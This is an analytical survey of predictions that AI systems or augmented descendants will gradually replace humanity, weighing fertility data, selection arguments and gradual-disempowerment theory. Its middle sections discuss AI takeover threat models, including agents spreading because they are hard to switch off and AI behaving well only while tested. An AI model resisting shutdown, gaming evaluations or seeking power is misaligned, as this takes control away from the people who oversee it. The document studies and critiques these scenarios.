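# Predictions that AI-augmented successors will gradually replace Homo sapiens, and the evidence for and against them

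## The prediction and the steps it depends on

The gradual phase-out of humanity is a predicted end of *Homo sapiens* that would take many generations and involve no single catastrophe. People would become fewer, lose influence or change, and AI systems, human-AI hybrids or biologically altered descendants would take their place. This differs from the better-known warning that a powerful AI might quickly kill everyone. People who predict a gradual phase-out often point to falling birth rates, which demographers have recorded for decades, as either the way humans will disappear or the first sign that they are disappearing.

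Marcus van der Erve, a sociologist and physicist in Antwerp, has given the clearest short statement of the prediction. In January 2025 the Imagining the Digital Future Center, an American research centre, asked invited contributors how AI would change the experience of being human over the next decade. It published their nearly 200 essays as *Being Human in 2035*. Van der Erve (2025) replied with six points, the last of which extends far beyond that decade. He predicts that fertility will keep falling, leading to a "gradual, long-term phase-out of Homo sapiens" while a successor he calls "HomAI sapiens" rises.

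The other five points concern decisions, work and status:

1. People will rely on AI to improve their decisions, and AI will often steer them without their noticing.
2. People who think in terms of competition and survival will miss the chance of "mutual aid", meaning cooperation in which each side keeps its identity. Van der Erve expects AI systems to take to it naturally, since they lack hormones and a survival instinct.
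3. Most people will use AI as unthinkingly as they use electricity, and some will denounce it as an alien intelligence.
4. People will exploit AI and robots for their own ends, even if robot-rights groups appear.
5. The pursuit of efficiency will lead to an expected "age of abundance" that turns out to be an "age of relevance", in which only the truly relevant survive.

Van der Erve then introduces the phase-out with "As a result", but none of the five points concerns births, so it is hard to see what the phase-out results from. The essay gives no date, population figure or model, and no mechanism linking AI to the number of children people have. Van der Erve thinks humanity could still choose balance over obsolescence, but hints that it probably won't.

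*Homai Sapiens* (2019), an earlier article by van der Erve, argued that algorithms help people make better choices and so live longer, and that these longer lives lower the fertility rate. This confuses the fertility rate with the birth rate. Longer lives add older people to the population, which lowers the number of births per thousand inhabitants, but a woman who lives to 95 instead of 80 does not have fewer children as a result. The article took its causes of falling fertility from Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson's book on population decline, and none of them (urbanisation, work away from home, contraception and women's education) involves AI. It took its date from William Poundstone's estimate that humanity has about 760 years left. Poundstone derived that estimate from a general Bayesian argument about how long things last, which assumes no particular cause of extinction and so does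 not support the one van der Erve proposed.

Other writers give numbers. Subhash Kak, a computer scientist at Oklahoma State University, warned that the world population could fall as low as 100 million by 2300 or 2380, according to NDTV's *AI May Reduce World Population To 100 Million By 2300, Expert Warns* (2025). Kak expects unemployment to cause the decline because people will not want children who have no prospect of work. The figure comes from demographers whom Kak does not identify, and a fall to 100 million would not be extinction. In *Human Extinction*, the demographers Swanson and Tayman (2025) calculate that the last human will die in 2394, without including AI in the calculation. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, also forecasts extinction through low fertility. In Dougan's forecast, machines replace the missing workers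 but remain tools and stop running when the last person dies. None of these writers predicts a successor to humans, as van der Erve does without calculating a date.

### Four outcomes under one word

"Phase-out" can refer to at least four outcomes, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

The population may dwindle to nothing because people have too few children for too long. The philosopher Émile Torres, writing in Salon (2023), uses "terminal extinction" for the permanent disappearance of the species and "final extinction" for its disappearance without successors. Dougan forecasts final extinction, while Van der Erve forecasts extinction that is terminal but not final, since HomAI sapiens survives. In either case, the species would end somewhat before the last person died, because a very small population lacks the genetic diversity to persist. Torres (2025), in *If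 Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, gives a range of 150 to 40,000 people for the minimum viable population.

A different possibility is that humans survive, perhaps in their billions, while AI systems make the decisions and do the work that once gave people influence. Van der Erve's first five points mostly describe this outcome, which is called gradual disempowerment. Whether it counts as the end of humanity depends on what "humanity" means. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that destroys people's ability to reason, and a dependence on technology so great that people lose their intelligence. In both cases she would hold that humanity has ended although *Homo sapiens* has not.

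Humans may also become something else through ordinary evolution or augmentation, which means adding to human abilities through implants, genetic engineering or close reliance on AI. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Essays Part III* summarizes the view of the futurist Jim Dator, another contributor to the 2025 study, that humans are constantly mutating through both natural and artificial evolution. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whom Finneron-Burns quotes, thinks such a change would not necessarily be a catastrophe and might be very desirable, depending on what people become.

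Finally, people may deliberately hand over to their successors. In a 2019 article, Van der Erve urged humanity to face its extinction and consciously pass on "the baton of progress", which Neanderthals never had the chance to do. The technology writer Kevin Kelly has proposed the milder step of handing over economic work. In 2017, the philosopher Derek Shiller argued that if artificial beings would live much better lives than humans, humans should engineer their own extinction to free resources for them. Finneron-Burns rejects this conclusion, arguing that people's kinship with their own kind matters to them, even if it would not matter from the point of view of the cosmos.

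### Extinction, pseudoextinction and the edge of a species

Biologists distinguish true extinction, in which a line of descent stops, from pseudoextinction, in which the line continues but its members change so much that taxonomists give them a new name. Where the fossil record has gaps, the choice between one species name and two can be arbitrary. According to Memorial University's *Evolutionary species and chronospecies*, biologists count a single changing lineage as one species if they recognise the connection, and as two species separated by a pseudoextinction if they do not.

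The distinction affects how often species seem to disappear. Silvestro, Warnock and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the gap between palaeontological and neontological speciation and extinction rate estimates*, write the extinction rate in the fossil record as

μ* = μ + λₐ + λβ

Here μ is the rate at which lines end without descendants, λₐ is the rate at which one species turns into another without branching, and λβ is the rate at which a species splits into two new ones and ceases to exist under its old name. Family trees of living species yield only μ. Silvestro and colleagues compared rates from fossils with rates from family trees for nine groups of organisms. The rates agreed in three groups under the standard model and in eight when the model included λₐ and λβ. Much of what looks like extinction in fossils may therefore be replacement by descendants.

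There is also a mixed case, perhaps the most relevant one here, in which one part of a species changes into a new species while the remaining populations die out at about the same time. According to Frozen Evolution's *True extinctions, dying out of species, are sometimes difficult to distinguish*, palaeontologists would probably read this as a pseudoextinction, although real extinction has occurred. A future in which a minority augments itself and everyone else dwindles would be an example. Someone looking back much later might see humanity smoothly improving, although most human family lines had ended.

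Biologists also disagree about where one species stops and the next begins, and Neanderthals are the standard disputed case. Under the biological species concept, populations belong to one species if they interbreed in nature and have fertile offspring. The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne applies that test in *Neanderthals are Homo sapiens* (Why Evolution Is True, 2026) and places Neanderthals in our species because many living people carry their genes. Hawks does the same for the Denisovans, another ancient population, in *The humanity of a new Denisovan*. But Meneganzin and Stringer (2024) treat Neanderthals as a separate species in *Homo sapiens, Neanderthals and Speciation Complexity in Palaeoanthropology*. Davis, in *Homo sapiens and Neanderthals were becoming reproductively isolated*, reports that Chris Stringer counts over 30 rival species concepts and describes a gradual separation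 over more than 400,000 years that was still incomplete when Neanderthals vanished.

The two camps mostly agree on the facts. Modern people have little Neanderthal DNA on the X chromosome, which suggests that hybrids had trouble reproducing. Coyne accepts this as a sign that the two populations were becoming separate species, but replies that the process "got derailed". The start of our own species is just as unclear. Live Science gives estimates from 300,000 to 1 million years ago, depending partly on the definition, so no one should expect a more precise date for its end.

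All these views rely on descent, however, so van der Erve's comparison with the Neanderthals fails. Van der Erve defines Homai sapiens as an algorithm-based species that can exist in any physical form, and describes people who follow their phones' suggestions as interbreeding with it. Neanderthals who interbred with *Homo sapiens* had children, and their DNA survives, but people who take advice from an algorithm have children who inherit nothing from it. If only AI systems of this kind remained, biologists would have to record a true extinction, whatever the AI had learned from human data.

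### How a population shrinks

The arithmetic behind the dwindling outcome starts with the total fertility rate (TFR), the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years and gave birth at each age at a given year's rate for women of that age. Replacement fertility is the TFR at which a generation just replaces itself. About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so women need 2.05 children on average to have one daughter each. Allowing for girls who die young raises this slightly, to about 2.1 (United Nations, *The impact of population momentum on future population growth*, 2017). For the world as a whole, where mortality is higher, replacement fertility is about 2.2, which is close to recent estimates of actual fertility.

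A population does not start to shrink as soon as fertility falls below that level. On an imaginary island, everyone lives through three 30-year stages, as child, parent and grandparent, and nobody dies early, so replacement is exactly two children per woman. The island has 100 grandparents, 200 parents and 400 children, because women have been having four children each. Women then begin to have fewer children.

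| Years from now | Two children per woman (children + parents + grandparents) | 1.5 children per woman (children + parents + grandparents) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 + 200 + 100 = 700 | 400 + 200 + 100 = 700 |
| 30 | 400 + 400 + 200 = 1,000 | 300 + 400 + 200 = 900 |
| 60 | 400 + 400 + 400 = 1,200 | 225 + 300 + 400 = 925 |
| 90 | 400 + 400 + 400 = 1,200 | 169 + 225 + 300 = 694 |

At replacement fertility the island still grows by 71 per cent before it levels off. At 1.5 children it grows for 60 years and then loses a quarter of its people every generation. This growth after fertility has dropped is called population momentum, and it comes from the many young people who have yet to become parents. Momentum can also prolong a decline. The United Nations calculates that Japan would keep shrinking for several decades even if its fertility returned to 2.1 at once, because it has relatively few people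 of childbearing age. The current growth of the world's population is therefore not evidence against a phase-out, and a decline would be slow to reverse.

Once population momentum has run out, the size of each generation is that of the previous one multiplied by the ratio of actual fertility to replacement fertility. At a TFR of 1.35, the long-run level in Dougan's main forecast, that ratio is 0.64, and the population falls tenfold about every 150 years. Dougan forecasts 10 million people in 2549, 1 million in 2700 and 10,000 in 3002. With a TFR of 0.6, the population reaches 10,000 in 2434. If the TFR instead stayed at 1.84, the level the United Nations projects for 2100, the fall to 10,000 would take about 3,000 years. All these projections lead to extinction, but the date depends almost entirely on a future fertility level that nobody can observe yet.

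Swanson and Tayman's extinction date of 2394 depends on fertility continuing to fall, rather than just staying low. They found that the ratio of small children to adults of childbearing age fell by 7.5 per cent between 2019 and 2024, and assumed it would keep falling by 7.5 per cent every five years without limit. That is roughly equivalent to half a child per woman by 2124 and one child for every ten women by 2224. In their other scenario, all births stop in 2024 and the last people die around 2134. Low fertility alone therefore cannot end the species in less than about a century, and at any fertility level so far seen across a large country it would take several centuries.

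### The chain of steps

The full prediction, in which falling births remove humans and an augmented successor replaces them, is true only if five things hold:

1. AI lowers births, or at least does not raise them.
2. Fertility stays below replacement for centuries.
3. No group or policy reverses the decline.
4. Augmented successors appear and reproduce.
5. The successors take humanity's place.

Fertility was falling long before modern AI and could keep falling without it, so AI's effect on births would matter to the prediction only if it pushed them back up. Those who see a stronger link between AI and births disagree about its direction. Kak expects job losses to discourage people from having children. Dougan thinks machines will keep a shrinking society comfortable, removing the hardship that might have led people to have more children. Appia Institute's *Fewer Children, AI, and Providence*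 (2025) argues instead that having fewer children creates the need for machines.

The hardest condition to meet is that fertility stays below replacement. The world average can be below replacement while a few communities are well above it. If even one of them kept having large families and kept most of its children as members, it would eventually make up most of the population. Extinction therefore requires that no such community, in any century, manages to keep doing both.

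Low fertility is also hard to reconcile with successors that reproduce. If the successors are people with implants or edited genes who have children in the usual way, their children are included in the birth statistics. If they have enough children to spread, fertility is no longer below replacement. Both conditions can hold in the long run only if successors multiply in some other way, such as by copying software or manufacturing bodies, or if taxonomists have stopped counting them as human.

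The four outcomes differ greatly in how much of this they need.

| Outcome | AI does not raise births | Fertility below replacement for centuries | No reversal | Successors appear and reproduce | Successors take humanity's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population dwindles to nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Humans survive, AI holds their roles | No | No | No | No | In roles only |
| Humans change into something else | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
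| People hand over deliberately | No | No | No | Yes, though they may be machines | Yes |
| Van der Erve's full prediction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AI could take over human roles without any fall in births. This could happen within decades, with ten billion people alive, so evidence that AI is replacing workers or decision-makers does not show whether the species is dying out. Humans could also change into something else while their population grows, provided that the altered form spreads to everyone or outlasts the rest. A deliberate handover requires that people agree to it, or that those who disagree cannot prevent it, and this condition is outside the chain.

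## Theoretical arguments that AI would displace humans

Most writers who expect machines to displace people argue that if machines can do what people do at lower cost, and can also multiply, competition will cause people to lose ground even if no one agrees to it. This argument is older than the computer, and its early versions contain most of what the modern ones rely on.

### From Butler to Moravec

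In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler, an English author living in New Zealand, argued in a Christchurch newspaper that humans were "creating our own successors", because machines were developing much faster than animals or plants. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces the idea from Butler to the 1950s. Butler expected people to survive, kept by machines much as people keep horses and dogs, because the machines would need people to feed, repair and build them. But he also imagined a time when machines could reproduce on their own, which would remove this reason for keeping people.

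In the novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler added that people work hard on machines that make better machines because they profit from each improvement, so machines could displace humans without anyone intending it. Around 1867, Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, had described in a talk at Cambridge how selection could act on machines. A machine that makes others like itself, he said, will produce slightly different copies, and those that find fuel most easily will stay active longest.

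In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal imagined space colonies that build further colonies and compete for sunlight and asteroid material. He also thought that people might replace their bodies part by part with machinery, and that humanity might split into a technological branch and a natural one. In that case, the successors would descend from humans, and the natural branch might survive.

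People have long passed on knowledge outside their genes, but only human minds could carry it. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that once machines can carry and improve this knowledge unaided, it can continue without human genes. In a later book, *Robot*, he described how people might then disappear, as robot industries competing for matter, energy and space pushed prices too high for people to afford to live.

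### Selection among machines

Nick Bostrom turned these ideas into a more careful argument with three premises in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). The first is that many future agents will be able to copy and modify themselves. The second is that the things people value, such as consciousness and enjoyment, take resources that an agent could use to copy itself. The third is that no authority will be strong enough to restrain the competition. If all three hold, agents that use all their resources to multiply will crowd out those that use some for play, art or friendship.

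In one of Bostrom's scenarios, uploaded human minds hand over one mental task after another to specialised software until nobody conscious is left. He presented his scenarios as possibilities, and the winners in them could equally be altered humans or AI systems.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, applies natural selection to AI directly. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues as follows:

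1. Competition between companies and between armed forces will weaken human control over which AI systems spread, so natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development.
2. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
3. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish. Since they will also be more capable than people, people could lose control of their future.

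"Selfish" has an unusually wide meaning here, covering any behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, intentionally or not. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a broader survey by Hendrycks and colleagues that restates the argument in one section, counts an AI system as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that are harder to understand, even though many of those people would call it useful.

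Whether natural selection applies to AI depends on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must multiply faster than others.

AI systems meet all three conditions, though not equally well. They vary because companies build different models and customers adapt them to different jobs, but a million agents running on copies of one model vary much less than a million animals do. Resemblance is the easiest condition to meet, since developers can copy software exactly and reuse designs and training data when they build a new system. Some systems also clearly spread more than others. Hendrycks compares them to web browsers. Users abandoned Internet Explorer for Chrome, and Microsoft then built its next browser on the technology underlying Chrome.

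A small difference in growth rates is enough to change the makeup of a population. Suppose half of a company's AI agents are easy to switch off, and half are hard to switch off because other systems depend on them. The number of easy ones grows by 10 per cent a month and the number of hard ones by 20 per cent, only because staff hesitate to delete the hard ones. After 20 months, 85 per cent of the agents are hard to switch off, although nobody wanted this.

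Hendrycks supports the general claim with the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies each individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term on the right measures selection and is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term measures the change in the trait between an individual and its copies. Nothing in the equation refers to genes, so Hendrycks can apply it to software.

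However, people could resist selection through the second term. In animals this term is usually small because parents cannot redesign their young, but software developers can redesign every new version. If the company in the example made each new agent easier to switch off, it could cancel the effect of selection completely. So the three conditions establish that selection acts on AI systems, but not that it outweighs deliberate design. Hendrycks accepts that the open question is how strong the selection pressure will be. He argues that it will be strong if AI systems change quickly, exist in many varieties and serve rivals who would be badly hurt by falling behind.

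The selection argument in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" also does not fully support the paper's title. Selection among AI systems determines which AI systems spread. Humans are not a variant in that population, so selection within it does not by itself reduce their number, just as selection among dogs does not reduce the number of cats. To compare humans with AI, Hendrycks adds a separate argument about ability. Processors switch at least a million times faster than neurons, so a machine that thought at that speed could do about 11 days of human thinking in one second. It could also copy itself perfectly, while people need some 20 years to raise an adult. These advantages are a good reason to expect AI systems to win contests with people, but they do not establish whether people would survive losing. Hendrycks himself concludes that humans could become a "displaced, second-class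 species", an outcome short of extinction.

### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), argues for succession without relying on natural selection. He gave a talk called "AI Succession" in 2023. In the same year, according to Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued at a Toronto conference that it may one day be desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced AI systems autonomy. In 2025 he set out the full argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

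1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will go on from human-level intelligence to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. He gives no date.

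The second step is stronger than the argument needs. Developers have built very capable systems whose inner workings they understand poorly, so people may be able to create intelligence without understanding it. Most of the argument depends on the fourth step. The best comparison in its favour comes from Hendrycks, who notes that tigers and gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide. A comparison among people counts against it, because the most intelligent people do not generally run countries or own the most land. The gap between humans and gorillas is much larger than the gaps among humans, so the animal comparison is probably the better guide if AI goes far beyond human ability, and the comparison among people is probably better if it does not.

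Even if all four steps are true, the conclusion allows for a future in which augmented people, who could be our grandchildren, hold power. Because it concerns power, it is also compatible with a large and comfortable human population. Patel accepted the four steps but objected that they don't establish which kind of change is coming. Patel said that someone in Russia in the 1900s might have wanted change and still have had good reason to ask what kind before supporting it. Sutton replied that people should try to make the future good but also recognise how little control they have over it.

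Sutton and Hendrycks also disagree about how AI will develop. Sutton thinks the age of replicators, such as plants and people, is giving way to an age of design, in which AI systems may not replicate at all. Hendrycks would still apply natural selection to such systems, because selection requires only that new versions resemble old ones. But more thorough design increases the second term in the Price equation, which measures the changes made between one version and the next, so it becomes harder to predict the outcome from selection alone.

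### Why being outnumbered is not enough

None of these arguments so far implies that the human population would shrink. If there were 10 million AI agents today and their number doubled every year, they would outnumber a constant human population of 8 billion within ten years.

| Years from now | AI agents | Humans | Humans as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 8 billion | 99.9% |
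| 5 | 320 million | 8 billion | 96% |
| 10 | 10.2 billion | 8 billion | 44% |
| 15 | 328 billion | 8 billion | 2.4% |
| 20 | 10.5 trillion | 8 billion | 0.08% |

The AI agents begin to outnumber people during the tenth year. After 20 years people make up less than a thousandth of the total, although their number has not changed. Chickens already outnumber people by about three to one without replacing them.

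The doubling could not continue indefinitely because it would require too much energy. If each agent used 100 watts, roughly what a human body uses, 10.5 trillion agents would need about 50 times as much energy as humanity uses today. Long before reaching that number, the agents would be competing with other users for power, land and materials, which could make the doubling dangerous.

Under the ecological principle of competitive exclusion, two populations limited by the same resource cannot coexist indefinitely. Each population grows when the unused amount of the resource is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below that level. Suppose the level is 10 units for people and 2 for AI systems. The AI systems will multiply until only 2 units are left. People will start to decline once the amount drops below 10 and will continue to decline until none remain, even if nobody attacks them.

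This result depends on strong assumptions: the same resource limits both populations, neither has a reserved supply, and conditions stay the same for long enough. Land could be such a resource, because solar farms and data centres can occupy land that would otherwise grow wheat. If people keep enough farmland to feed themselves, and no AI system can buy or seize it, the model no longer predicts that they will die out.

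In a market economy, what matters is whether people can pay. Their numbers will be in danger if

wages + income from property + public payments < cost of the necessities of life

for a large part of humanity over a long time. An argument for displacement therefore has to explain how all three sources of income could fail, or how necessities could become so expensive that the three together no longer cover them.

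### How institutions could stop depending on people

The most detailed explanation of this kind is *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025). Their argument does not require AI to seek power or improve suddenly. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems depend on human labour and thought. If AI removes that dependence, voting and consumer choice will also protect people less, because people will have less to bargain with.

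People are both the economy's main producers and its main customers. Labour has received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. A company that replaces staff with cheaper AI gains on its rivals, so the rivals follow. Workers then have less to spend, and businesses have less reason to produce what workers want. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages first rise, then collapse shortly before machines can do every task. Rising wages over the next few years would therefore not refute their prediction, which makes it harder to test.

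Culture, including songs, customs and ideologies, has always needed human minds to spread, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas to each other would remove this limit. An early and mostly harmless case was "Sydney", a moody personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared its conversations, which then entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' systems.

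States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly in tracing much of public education and political representation to this need. Governments that live on oil money can more easily ignore their citizens, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be able to as well. It would also have less to fear from its citizens. Governments know that soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might not refuse.

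Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy state to correct a bad economy only moves the problem from the economy to the government. If the government supports everyone who has lost a job, people depend on it for their income, while it no longer depends on them for taxes. Meanwhile, companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying and advertising to protect it.

Most of this could happen without anyone dying. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich, perhaps richer than now, but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet basic needs because AI businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and companies stop maintaining supply chains that only people use. Food could become scarce while entertainment remained almost free. If this lasted, the human population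 would fall.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents a shorter version of the argument as a flowchart, in which AI displaces workers and people can no longer afford to survive. This argument is incomplete because it omits property income and public payments, which are what the two sides disagree about.

In this scenario, people run out of necessities and the population declines mainly through early deaths, whereas van der Erve expects people to have fewer children. The decline may also be much faster than the phase-out he describes. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who thinks humanity may gradually hand over control to AI and then die from pollution, resource depletion or war. In the version Critch finds most likely, the last people die between 2040 and 2050.

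Human disempowerment does not guarantee a successor either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control because AI disrupts the systems they rely on, even if no AI system gains control. A disrupted food supply, for example, might kill millions without producing a successor to humanity. Control also comes in degrees, and one group can lose it while another keeps it.

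### Objections and replies

*People choose which AI systems survive.* Farmers made wild cattle docile by choosing which animals could breed, and AI companies likewise choose which models to copy. This kind of selection produces animals and models that serve people, however many there are.

Hendrycks gives two main replies. The first is that nobody chooses which AI systems to use for humanity as a whole. A careful company can lose to a careless one, and an AI system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it. The second is that testing can reward the appearance of good behaviour. Volkswagen's engineers used software that recognised emissions tests and lowered emissions only during them. A capable AI system might similarly behave well only while it is being tested.

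These replies show that selection by people could produce bad AI systems, but people would still be choosing them. The comparison with cattle fails only if AI systems design and choose their own replacements, because cattle do not control their own breeding.

*Comparative advantage guarantees that people will have work.* Economists have known since David Ricardo that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can design 100 parts or translate 100 pages, while a person can design one part or translate 10 pages. The machine could design a whole part in the time it takes to translate a page, but the person could design only a tenth of one in the time they take to translate a page. It therefore makes sense for the person to translate and the machine to design, and if machines are scarce, the person may earn a good living.

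Comparative advantage does not guarantee a wage high enough to live on. If anyone can rent another machine that translates 100 pages an hour for $1, each page costs one cent, and a person who translates 10 pages an hour can earn no more than 10 cents an hour. That person may starve despite having a comparative advantage. Something similar happened to horses. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from more than 20 million in the 1910s to about 3 million in 1960, although there was still work that horses could do.

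People could live on falling wages if necessities became cheaper as fast. Cheap machine labour should lower the cost of farming, building and medicine, but it cannot create more land, and AI systems would compete with people for energy. Korinek and Stiglitz, two economists whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, consider the possibility that AI systems multiply until competition makes basic goods unaffordable. Thomas Malthus feared a similar result from human population growth. Comparative advantage therefore protects people while machines are expensive or scarce, but may not afterwards.

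*People could live on what they own.* Unlike horses, people own land and shares, and they can vote for public payments. If the economy grew a thousandfold while the human share of income fell from 100 per cent to 1 per cent, people would still have ten times as much income as before. This is the main reason to think that people could lose relative influence without becoming poor.

Some goods, such as land, do not become more plentiful as the economy grows. One per cent of world income might therefore buy only about one per cent of the land for sale, however rich the world becomes. Landowners could keep their land and profit from its rising price, but people who own nothing would need help from landowners or the state.

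The law might also stop protecting owners who had become weak. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that people would always be able to defend their property rights. Beren Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues also cite, points out that England's landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This is good evidence that owning capital does not preserve power, but weak evidence that it would not keep its owners alive, since the aristocrats did not starve and some of their descendants still own the estates.

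Every argument that competition will displace humans fails if someone can end the competition. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) defines a singleton as a single decision-making authority at the highest level, and argues that a good one could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might never solve. For example, it could tax or forbid agents that spend all their resources on multiplying. Hendrycks suggests a less centralised arrangement in which many AI systems and people join forces against any system that tries to seize power. He concedes that this works only while no single system is stronger than all the others combined, and that the AI systems could turn against people instead.

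Governments have sometimes cooperated when they feared a technology enough. Hendrycks cites nuclear arms control and American aviation, where regulators approve new designs and deaths in commercial flights fell by 95 per cent in 20 years. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful, and expect limits on AI to gain time at best. They argue that the temptation to evade a limit grows with the profit lost by obeying it, and that countries that keep people in charge could fall behind countries that do not.

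Sutton opposes any central authority. According to NUS News, he told an audience in Singapore that such authorities may abuse their power and become authoritarian. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) again recommends decentralised cooperation and calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe. However, if the first of his four steps is a choice that people could make differently, succession is inevitable only if their refusal to coordinate is too. Bostrom recognises this more clearly, because he makes the absence of such an authority an explicit condition of his argument.

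*People would fight back.* In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the sociological version of this objection, criticising Kulveit and colleagues for counting only feedback that makes matters worse. Losing jobs or political rights normally leads people to organise. Jedlička expects movements and counter-movements, different policies in different countries, and open conflict. These could begin before the most capable systems arrive, because people also react to what they expect. A bank can collapse after a false rumour if enough customers believe it, and fear of AI could likewise change how governments treat it. Jedlička also cites the historian Alex Roland's view that people decide whether to use what an invention makes possible.

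The criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts, regulation and revolt. They argue that each of these works less well once employers, governments and armies no longer need the people involved. A strike, for example, costs an employer nothing if the workers aren't needed. Resistance therefore has its best chance while people still do much of the work and staff the police and the army, and the warning signs would have to be clear by then. If relative disempowerment comes with rising incomes and good public services, as Kulveit and colleagues think it might, many people may see little to resist until they have lost most of their bargaining power. Neither Jedlička nor Kulveit and colleagues show whether people would act in time.

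## What birth data and population projections show

The theories of displacement are mostly about work, property and power, and none of them establishes that people will have fewer children. Fertility has fallen, however. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) puts the world average at about five children per woman in 1950 and a little above two today. Two-thirds of people now live in countries where the average is below two. Whether this threatens the species depends on how much further fertility falls and how long it stays low.

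### Has the world fallen below replacement?

Most work on the subject starts from the United Nations' estimates and projections, which the UN last revised in 2024. Its central projection is that the world population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then start to fall. No newer revision seems to have appeared by November 2026, when the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde published an essay in Foreign Affairs. Kayhan's Persian version of the essay still calls the 2024 figures the latest.

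Fernández-Villaverde thinks those figures are too high. In *Terra Incognita* (2026), he and Norrick conclude that world fertility is probably below replacement already. They put it at no more than 2.19 children per woman, according to Al-Ahed News' *World Faces Historic Population Decline*, and replacement fertility at about 2.20. The UN does not expect fertility to fall below replacement for another two decades. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, three decades earlier than the UN does, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

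A gap of 0.01 is too small to measure. Swanson and Tayman list three current estimates of world fertility: 2.2 from the Population Reference Bureau, 2.25 from the UN and 2.29 from the US Census Bureau. Fernández-Villaverde has also moved the date of the crossing, from 2023 in an interview with Thompson, *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, to 2025 in the Foreign Affairs essay *The Luxury of Children* (2026). The exact year matters little, because population momentum will keep the total growing for decades. The size of the peak matters more, and projections of it differ by about 1.3 billion people.

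The best evidence against the UN's birth projections comes from countries that count their births well. *Czy ludzkość przestała się rozmnażać?* (2026), an article in the Polish technology magazine CHIP, reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick studied 37 countries with more than a million people and birth registration that the UN considers at least 90 per cent complete. These countries registered about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 per cent. The shortfall was 24.1 per cent in Thailand, 33.4 per cent in South Africa and 36.5 per cent in Colombia.

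Errors of that size are serious, but the 37 countries account for a small share of the world's births. If 1.65 million births are 9.3 per cent of the projected number, the UN had projected about 17.7 million births there, or roughly 13 per cent of the world total. Correcting these countries alone would lower world fertility from the UN's 2.25 births per woman to about 2.22. World fertility could be below replacement only if it has kept falling since 2024 or if the UN's figures are also too high for countries without good counts, both of which are plausible. Swanson and Tayman cite a study of 194 countries which found that civil registration captured only 77 per cent of births, so demographers have to rely on surveys, censuses and statistical models for much of the world.

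The models' fertility estimates can be too high or too low. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suspect that the UN overestimates fertility in countries where registration has improved quickly, because it still adjusts for unregistered births that are now being registered. Late registration has the opposite effect, because some births from the most recent years have not yet been recorded. Estimates for Mexico show how much the method can matter. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) uses a present-day level of 1.8 children per woman, based on UN data, while a Bulgarian news article, *TikTok вместо секс?*, gives 1.2 for 2024. Fertility does not normally drop by a third in a year or two, so at least one of these figures is probably far off.

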